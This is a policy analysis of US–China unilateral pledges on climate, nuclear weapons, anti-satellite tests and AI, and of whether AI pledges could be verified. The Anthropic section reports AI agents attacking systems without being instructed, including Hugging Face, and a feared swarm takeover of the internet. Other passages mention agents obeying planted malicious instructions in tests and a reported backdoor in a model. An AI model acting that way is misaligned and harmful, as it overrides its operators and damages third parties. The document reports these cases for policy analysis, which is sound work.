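On November 12, 2014, Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in Beijing. They issued one document, but as in 1972, each country chose its own commitment and stated it in a separate paragraph.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Target announced in 2014 | Cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025 | Stop the growth of carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, or earlier if possible; get about 20 per cent of primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 |
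| Position in 2024 | About a fifth below the 2005 level | Non-fossil share just under 20 per cent; emissions growing slowly or not at all |
| Paris Agreement | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 | Member throughout |

The joint announcement addressed a political problem for each government. In 1997 the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. Obama could now tell Congress that China had accepted a limit of its own. Chinese leaders had long refused to let foreigners set a limit for them, and they had picked this one themselves. It also suited their existing plans, since city dwellers were angry about air pollution and the government wanted its solar and wind industries to grow.

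Republicans attacked the bargain as lopsided. Mitch McConnell, soon to be Senate majority leader, said it required the Chinese "to do nothing at all for 16 years". That overlooked the energy target, which required China to start building clean power immediately, in an amount comparable to the entire American electricity system. But he was right that China's emissions could keep rising for years while American emissions fell.

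The announcement gave other governments less reason to wait, now that the two largest emitters had moved, and more than 180 countries submitted targets before or during the Paris conference of December 2015. According to the White House transcript, Obama said that September that the Beijing announcements had "encouraged other countries to step up". The Paris negotiators adopted the same design. Each country sets its own target and must report on it, but has no legal duty to meet it. They also borrowed a phrase from the Beijing text, which interprets the responsibilities of rich and poor countries "in the light of different national circumstances".

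The Paris Agreement's design let Obama join without asking the Senate for its consent. Avoiding a Senate vote was so sensitive an issue that on the last day of the conference the American delegation insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" in the clause on rich countries' targets. Obama and Xi formally brought their countries into the agreement together in September 2016, and it took effect two months later.

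The United States could leave the Paris Agreement as easily as it had joined. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, complaining that China could increase its emissions for 13 more years, an objection similar to McConnell's. Because the agreement imposed a waiting period, the United States was out only from November 2020 to February 2021, when it rejoined under Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. American funding was also unreliable. Obama had pledged $3 billion to a fund for poorer countries and delivered $1 billion before he left office, and Trump stopped the payments.

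Neither China nor any other country followed the United States when it first withdrew from the Paris Agreement. In September 2020, shortly before the withdrawal took effect, Xi tightened China's 2014 target and promised carbon neutrality before 2060. China's commitment had never depended on the American one, so the withdrawal did not release China from it, and Chinese manufacturers were by then selling solar panels and batteries to the world. In August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan but kept its targets.

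American withdrawal may still have affected how much China offered. In September 2025 Xi announced a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from peak emissions by 2035, which many climate analysts thought far too small. With the United States absent, China had little competition for the role of responsible power and could satisfy most governments with a modest target.

The 2014 announcement's effect on emissions is harder to isolate. Obama's main regulation for power stations never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it and Trump's officials repealed it. American power companies still reached its 2030 goal about a decade early, mainly because gas and renewable power had become cheap. The announcement probably changed diplomacy more than it changed either country's emissions.

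### No first use and de-targeting

China made its oldest nuclear pledge on October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. It declared that it would never, at any time or under any circumstances, be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was unilateral and unconditional. China gave up little by making it, because a country with a handful of bombs would have been destroyed if it had attacked the United States or the Soviet Union first.

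For decades, China's nuclear forces were consistent with its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China kept a few hundred warheads at most and is thought to have stored most of them apart from their missiles, which made a sudden first strike impractical. These practices gave foreign governments better evidence than the declaration itself. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1982, but East German documents that came to light after the Cold War showed that Warsaw Pact forces had planned for early nuclear use. Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

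China has repeatedly asked other nuclear powers to join it in pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. In 1994 it gave the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft no-first-use treaty and exchanged no-first-use promises with Russia. In July 2024, in a working paper for a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it proposed that the five negotiate a mutual no-first-use treaty or issue a joint political statement to the same effect.

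Washington has not taken up the proposal, for reasons that predate it. The United States promises to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and some of those allies fear that a no-first-use pledge would invite a conventional attack. Obama considered making such a pledge in 2016 but decided against it, partly because allies objected. The Biden administration reviewed the question again and concluded in its 2022 nuclear strategy that no first use would bring "an unacceptable level of risk", because rivals could inflict strategic damage with non-nuclear weapons.

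American officials also doubt China's no-first-use pledge. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2024, roughly three times its estimate for 2020, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. China has dug hundreds of new missile silos and is working towards the ability to launch on warning of an attack. None of this violates the pledge, but a larger force on higher alert would make a first strike easier. Some American analysts ask whether China would count a conventional attack on its missiles as a nuclear first use. China has mostly declined American officials' requests for talks about the build-up.

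Beijing replies that the country with far more warheads should disarm first, and that its own expansion is defensive. Freeman notes that Washington and Moscow accepted limits after reaching rough parity, which China and the United States have not reached. Promises about the use of nuclear weapons appeal to the weaker side because they require no inspections and don't reveal how many warheads it has, which the stronger side wants to know.

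The United States and China have exchanged one nuclear pledge. In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in Beijing that neither country would target its strategic nuclear missiles at the other. China had earlier wanted any such deal to include an American no-first-use pledge, but it agreed without one. The timing helped both leaders, because India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May and American newspapers had reported that 13 of China's 18 long-range missiles were aimed at American cities.

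De-targeting had almost no military effect. Crews can load new target coordinates in minutes, and no foreign observer can see what is in a missile's computer. The five nuclear powers repeated the promise to one another in January 2022, when China was already building new missile silos. The promise has lasted because keeping it requires no sacrifice and neither side could detect a violation. Both are also true of the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

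### Anti-satellite tests

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, about 860 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. The United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008, but at a much lower altitude, so the debris soon fell out of orbit. India followed with a test in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. The Russian test left more than 1,500 trackable pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

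On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. She invited other countries to do the same, but the American commitment did not depend on their doing so. Like the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the pledge served the interests of the country that made it. The United States operated far more satellites than any other country, so it had the most to lose from debris, and it had already shown that it could hit a satellite with a missile.

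Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France made similar pledges before the end of the year. By late 2023, after the rest of the European Union had joined, 37 countries had made the pledge. Of these, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. China, Russia and India, the three other countries that had done so, made no pledge.

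In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. Chinese diplomats objected that the resolution restricted one kind of test while leaving countries free to develop, produce, deploy and use anti-satellite weapons. They argued that a country that had finished its tests could keep its weapons, while countries that started later could not test theirs. China wanted a binding treaty against weapons in space, which it and Russia had first proposed in 2008.

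Washington rejects that treaty for a similar reason. The draft would ban weapons placed in orbit, where China and Russia fear the United States will put missile defences, but not the ground-launched missiles that China has tested. It also includes no means of verification. Each government has proposed a rule that would mainly bind the other and dismissed the other's proposal as one-sided.

Yet China has carried out no known destructive anti-satellite test since 2007, though American officials say it has continued to test the technology without hitting a satellite. The 2007 test drew wide international criticism, and China has since launched a space station and a growing number of satellites, which debris from another test could damage. The American pledge cannot explain China's restraint, which began some 15 years earlier. China could resume destructive tests without breaking a pledge if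 its interests changed.

### Why did some pledges change behaviour?

The clearest change followed the cyber understanding, the only case in which one government had threatened the other with a specific penalty. Xi had a reason to want fewer visible break-ins before and after his state visit. But a threat keeps working only if the target expects relief for complying. Once tariffs were coming anyway, China had less to gain from restraint, and American officials had already used some of the pressure they might have saved for a breach.

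Domestic interests explain the fate of the climate pledges better than foreign pressure does. Chinese targets survived two American withdrawals because ministries, provinces and manufacturers had built plans around them. The American target had weaker support at home, and each change of party in the White House put it at risk. A pledge that no legislature has approved can therefore last much longer in one country than in the other, whatever the two presidents intended.

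The form of the pledges seems to have mattered less than whether each government could check the other's compliance. In 2015 the two governments published identically worded pledges and still accused each other of theft. Their climate pledges set quite different commitments, but they have had little need to argue over whether targets were met, because energy statistics and satellite measurements make large discrepancies hard to hide. Exact wording was most useful on Taiwan, where the dispute was about what each government accepted rather than what it was secretly doing.

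In both pledges that went unanswered, the government making the promise gave up less than it asked of its rival. China can promise not to use nuclear weapons first without weakening its commitments to allies, because none rely on its nuclear protection, whereas dozens rely on that of the United States. The United States depends heavily on satellites, so it gives up little by promising not to test anti-satellite missiles. The same promise would be a greater sacrifice for China, whose military may need to disable satellites in a war over Taiwan.

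Such offers can still attract other countries, as the 37 pledges on anti-satellite tests show, and they let a government claim to have led by example. To win over its rival, a government would probably also have to offer something the rival wanted, perhaps in another field. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly offered to accept the other's pledge in exchange for its own.

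## What has each country done about AI on its own, and has the other answered?

Washington and Beijing have each restricted AI at home without asking the other for anything. Some of these steps look like parallel restraint, since both countries have rules on testing models and both have published principles for military AI. But officials can write similar rules simply because they worry about similar accidents. A domestic rule becomes part of an exchange only if one government addresses it to the other, or if the other responds. Few of the main steps meet either condition:

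| Step | Addressed to | Reply from the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised 2023 | American commanders and weapons developers | None known |
| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | All governments | China did not endorse it |
| US federal testing of frontier models, since 2023 | American developers | China founded a safety institute in 2025 |
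| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, 2025–26 | Large developers | None known |
| Chinese registration and testing rules, since 2023 | Companies that serve the Chinese public | None known |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Chinese industry and regulators, with an English version for foreigners | None known |
| Chinese companies' safety commitments, 2024 | The Chinese industry | None known |
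| Xi's remarks on loss of control, July 2026 | All countries | No direct reply known |

### Rules for weapons

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences against mass missile attacks on a base, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon must report any change in the directive to Congress within 30 days, but the United States has made no promise to China about the policy.

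American diplomats offered similar principles to other countries at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. Their political declaration on military AI calls for senior officials to oversee high-risk uses, and for governments to review weapons for legality and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version repeated the 2022 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. China had not, although in The Hague it had joined the United States in endorsing a vaguer call to action from the Dutch and South Korean hosts. China may have objected to American sponsorship of the declaration as much as to its content. At a successor conference in Spain in February 2026, neither country would endorse even the hosts' text.

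China has published principles for military AI but no detailed rulebook like the Pentagon's. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon was unacceptable only if it was lethal, indiscriminate, free of human control throughout its mission, impossible to stop and able to evolve beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

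The United States and China may have traded language in their 2024 Lima readouts, with each getting one of its own phrases into the other's. Washington had wanted the sentence on nuclear weapons. The call to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" resembles a Chinese position paper of December 2021, which asked major powers for the same thing in nearly the same words. The drafting records are not public, so the wording is the only evidence.

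Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advises the two governments to build on the principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks (in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks mutual transparency will be hard to achieve in the near term. He would instead extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons and invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt it.

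### Testing and frontier laws in the United States

The Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao describes as treating the evaluation of frontier models as a matter of national security. The White House has since published an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

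China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It was founded in June 2025, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that favours an international halt to the race for superintelligence. That same month, the US government removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name. Chinese researchers presented CnAISDA abroad as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, so the American example probably had some influence. But Britain had created such an institute first, and about ten governments belonged to a network of them by late 2024. China may have wanted to join that group more than to reciprocate anything the United States had done.

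The strictest American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

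None of the three states made its law conditional on anything China does. A Chinese official would also be unwise to treat these laws as an American commitment, because Congress could still override them. Supporters of federal "preemption" tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

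### Registration, standards and promises in China

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on it. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable.

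These rules can delay a product. Baidu, for example, could not open its chatbot to the public until the end of August 2023, after the government had approved it. But many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The registration rules do not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, where a frontier model might first escape control. American state laws address catastrophic risks more directly, but they mostly let developers write their own safety frameworks. The two governments would therefore struggle to find equivalent restrictions to trade.

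The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to addressing the dangers that worry American researchers. A Chinese standards committee published the first version in September 2024 and a revision in September 2025, both with English translations. The revision added a principle on preventing loss of control, warned that models could spread knowledge useful for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and gave more attention to open-source models. The framework guides later standards but has no legal force of its own. American officials have not publicly offered to match it.

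Chinese companies have made promises as well. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China, while the American signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious threats and explain what the models could and could not do.

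The Chinese commitments, made through a domestic body seven months after the Seoul commitments, look like a partial response to them. They leave out the most demanding promise, to stop when the risk becomes intolerable. Still, companies in both countries now describe some of the same practices, and no official on either side had to concede anything. However, a company can quietly abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead.

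Xi himself told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Xiao notes that safety was one of the speech's four pillars. The head of China's Ministry of State Security later called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, so Xi's concern extended beyond a speech for foreigners.

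Xi addressed all countries and proposed no specific exchange with Washington. MIRI lists similar earlier statements by Chinese officials. In 2023 China's UN ambassador wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and at Davos in 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries. MIRI takes these as evidence that Beijing is willing to coordinate. The statements have been consistent over several years, but they are too general to show much about what China would give up.

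China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that July, which gave Washington a competing signal to interpret. Xiao says some people in American policy circles saw the organization as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The American reaction that can be traced was therefore suspicion of a new institution.

### When restrictions get an answer

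The two governments reciprocate more visibly when one harms the other. On September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On October 9, China announced new licensing rules for rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons manufacturers need. It would review license applications case by case if they were connected with AI that had potential military uses. China's Commerce Ministry cited national security but also complained about recent American restrictions. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, each government suspended its measure for a year.

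The suspensions were close to a pure example of reciprocal unilateral measures. Export rules are public, so officials could tell whether the other side had complied. Both sides were also removing restrictions they had imposed only weeks earlier, which is easier than accepting a new limit on something they want to do.

The export controls of autumn 2026 followed one another just as quickly, but the evidence for retaliation is much weaker. On October 16 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes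 effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Beijing's older reason for wanting such powers was its worry about promising companies moving abroad. In January 2026, it had begun reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese origins, complied with China's export rules. The draft may still give Beijing bargaining power in trade talks, but Chinese officials did not present it as punishment for a particular American act.

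Without passing a new law, Beijing could even use a licensing system to hold back the kind of powerful open-weight model that worries the House chairs. It could offer to do so in return for something from Washington. But the simpler route for open-source exports suggests that it does not currently plan to use the power this way.

On November 16 the United States announced a further restriction on Chinese access to advanced chips, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The new rule requires exporters to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

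Washington had been moving towards this rule before China's October draft. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the government in September to crack down on remote access to data centres outside China. Although the rule's date might suggest a reply to China's draft, the simplest explanation is that American officials were closing a gap in their existing controls.

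The rule may slow Chinese AI more than any voluntary pledge has. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. But China did not choose that delay and has no reason to reward Washington for it. Despite the new rule, the leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed to maintain the trade truce that was due to expire in January, so new restrictions do not always stop diplomacy.

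### Warnings about each other's models

Each country has also warned users about the other's AI. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The tests may well have been sound. But the White House had already told the centre to also examine Chinese models for political bias, so Beijing had grounds to see the work as part of the competition.

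In 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database said it had found a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao groups these acts with American scrutiny of Chinese models, robots and power equipment, and calls them a worrying "pattern of reciprocal actions". She shows that the acts happened in the same period, but not that one caused another. A vulnerability database publishes software flaws whatever the state of US–China relations. Alibaba was responding to a Chinese warning, and Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025.

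In early September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their outputs, a technique called distillation. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless. The ministry also said that many AI companies used distillation and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly. This reply was explicit but only verbal, and neither side changed its conduct because of it.

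Such warnings could help both countries if governments delivered them differently. A developer needs largely the same facts to fix a vulnerability whether a government sends them privately or publishes them to discredit the product. As a conciliatory gesture, a government could report a serious flaw through the new incident channel before telling the public. It would give up a chance to embarrass its rival, and the rival could see at once whether the information was true.

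### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can slow down without waiting for either government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on September 12 that the whole industry slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets without being instructed to, including systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

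His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

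Amodei also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, counted 12 references to China and quoted his prediction that the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by admitting that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

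The official response was milder but still unfriendly. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. In the ABC News report, Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The reaction fits Osgood's warning against mixing threats with conciliation. Amodei had offered restraint to American competitors while asking for a wider lead over China, so Chinese readers had little reason to see this as an invitation.

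On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company needed time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the files needed to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

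Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic推遲次代AI預訓練 自設14天冷卻期防失控* (方, 2026) adds that the company had found and repaired more than 18,000 security flaws, and that the delay could be extended if safety work fell short in January. OpenAI had already suspended training some powerful systems in September, so it was not responding to Anthropic's delay.

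Amodei asked lawmakers to require much more than Anthropic had done itself. He wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also wanted the government to be able to block training or deployment when safety has not kept up with capability. He proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve its successors. But he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's requests included three bills on chip controls, which are aimed at China.

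In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research, which includes most of the work that leads to better models, continues during the delay.

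If Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid automation, the forecasters think it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in a model from January 2027, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a rule on how companies use new models would postpone automation longer than a single delay in training one.

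China had not officially responded to the delay by December 5, and no Chinese company appears to have announced a similar one. Chinese business media reported the news without hostility. *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (樊, 2026) described the delay and the 14-day wait in two short paragraphs and noted that Democrats were about to regain control of Congress. 凤凰网 reported that Andrew Yoon, of the American non-profit CivAI, thought neither the 14-day wait nor the longer one would contain the risk. Five days is too short to conclude that Beijing will ignore the delay, since Khrushchev took six weeks to answer Johnson's proposal in 1964.

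Even so, the delay did little to invite China to reciprocate. Amodei announced it only after it had begun, did not ask Chinese companies to match it, and continued to support export controls. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would now spend its computing power on refining them. Outsiders could not easily tell, and a delay that fitted Anthropic's ordinary schedule would not show that it was willing to make a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 11 per cent that day, 方 reported, so investors did not seem to think it had sacrificed much, although the company also had other news.

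Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead. This sequence resembles GRIT, but one company cannot carry it out, because its competitors would continue and Beijing would have no assurance that the American government supported the pause. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said of strong regulation to control super intelligence, "Frankly, I won't allow that," according to BigGo Finance.

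## Could either side see whether an AI pledge was kept?

Suppose Trump ordered American companies to stop training their largest models for six months. China could photograph their data centres from orbit, but the pictures would not show whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese pause. Both GRIT and tit for tat assume that each side can see what the other has done. A government that can't tell restraint from cheating doesn't know whether to reward its rival or retaliate, and one misread move can start a long cycle of retaliation. Inspectors could settle some of these doubts, but governments often have good reasons to keep them out.

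### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state could remove this fear by opening every relevant building to its rival, but usually refuses because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

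In their model, one state may arm secretly while a rival watches it. Leaving discounting aside, the first state will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the state gains if it succeeds, and k is what the attempt costs. S, the most the rival can offer for compliance, is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

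Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the rival needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting it, rising to about 63 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent. Technologies that a state can develop quickly, which seem to include AI, therefore need closer monitoring.

Monitoring that reveals too much can also prevent a deal. Suppose any monitoring with more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating would reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The two states could then agree to limit the slower technology but not the faster one. If monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the model implies that they could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

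Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in several historical negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without using inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build in an open yard. They failed to limit land and air forces. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how much its stocks of war material had shrunk.

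After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons programmes, but Iraq had suspended them by 1996.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem for intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded they could not accept them themselves. US officials later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. A comparable device for AI would show that a data centre was training a large model without revealing anything else about the model.

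### Where AI falls on two scales

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Their first scale is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, a rival needs closer monitoring to catch a violation. Their second scale is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, inspectors who come to check one use will see many others. Vaynman and Volpe applied both scales to 24 weapon technologies:

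| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no deals |

They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, so a rival would need access to the code to tell them apart. But armed forces and companies will both use AI so widely that showing a rival the code could expose many other systems.

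The sceptics Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that proprietary models make effective verification impossible and that Beijing would ignore a deal while American courts enforced it at home. In a section that they say an AI model largely wrote, they add that neither computing time nor model weights can be effectively inspected or capped.

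These arguments are strongest against a pledge to limit AI in general. A narrower pledge could cover something much easier to see, such as the use of a very large data centre. The trade-off is likely to be more severe for China. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors reveal less about a country where the press reports freely and private companies own the sites, because much of the information is already public.

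### What outsiders could see

The five pledges that governments and researchers discuss most leave very different evidence:

| Pledge | Evidence available from outside | What only inspection or an inside source would show |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of nuclear launch | Published doctrine and official statements | How the command system works |
| No autonomous major strikes | Doctrine, exercises, attacks and captured weapons | Whether a person approved a particular strike |
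| Testing before release | Published results and tests of the released model | Whether the developer tested first, and what it found |
| Cap or pause on large training runs | Satellite images, electricity supply and chip sales | What the chips are computing |
| Publication of a safety framework | The document | Whether the developer follows it |

### Launch orders and autonomous strikes

A pledge to require human approval for nuclear launches is the hardest of these pledges to check. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the procedure for firing the missile. Data on power use and chips would not help either, since software that issues a launch order may need very little computing. No government would release such software for foreigners to test. Inspectors inside a command centre would learn how quickly the country could retaliate and how an enemy might prevent it from doing so,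 and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. The Western public did not learn of it until 1993. The American, British and French pledge of 2022 would be even harder to check, because it also covers the software that informs a leader's decision.

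Autonomous strikes are more visible because others can observe their effects. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to concentrate on managing behaviour rather than limiting capabilities. They acknowledge that a rival can then respond only after the damage is done.

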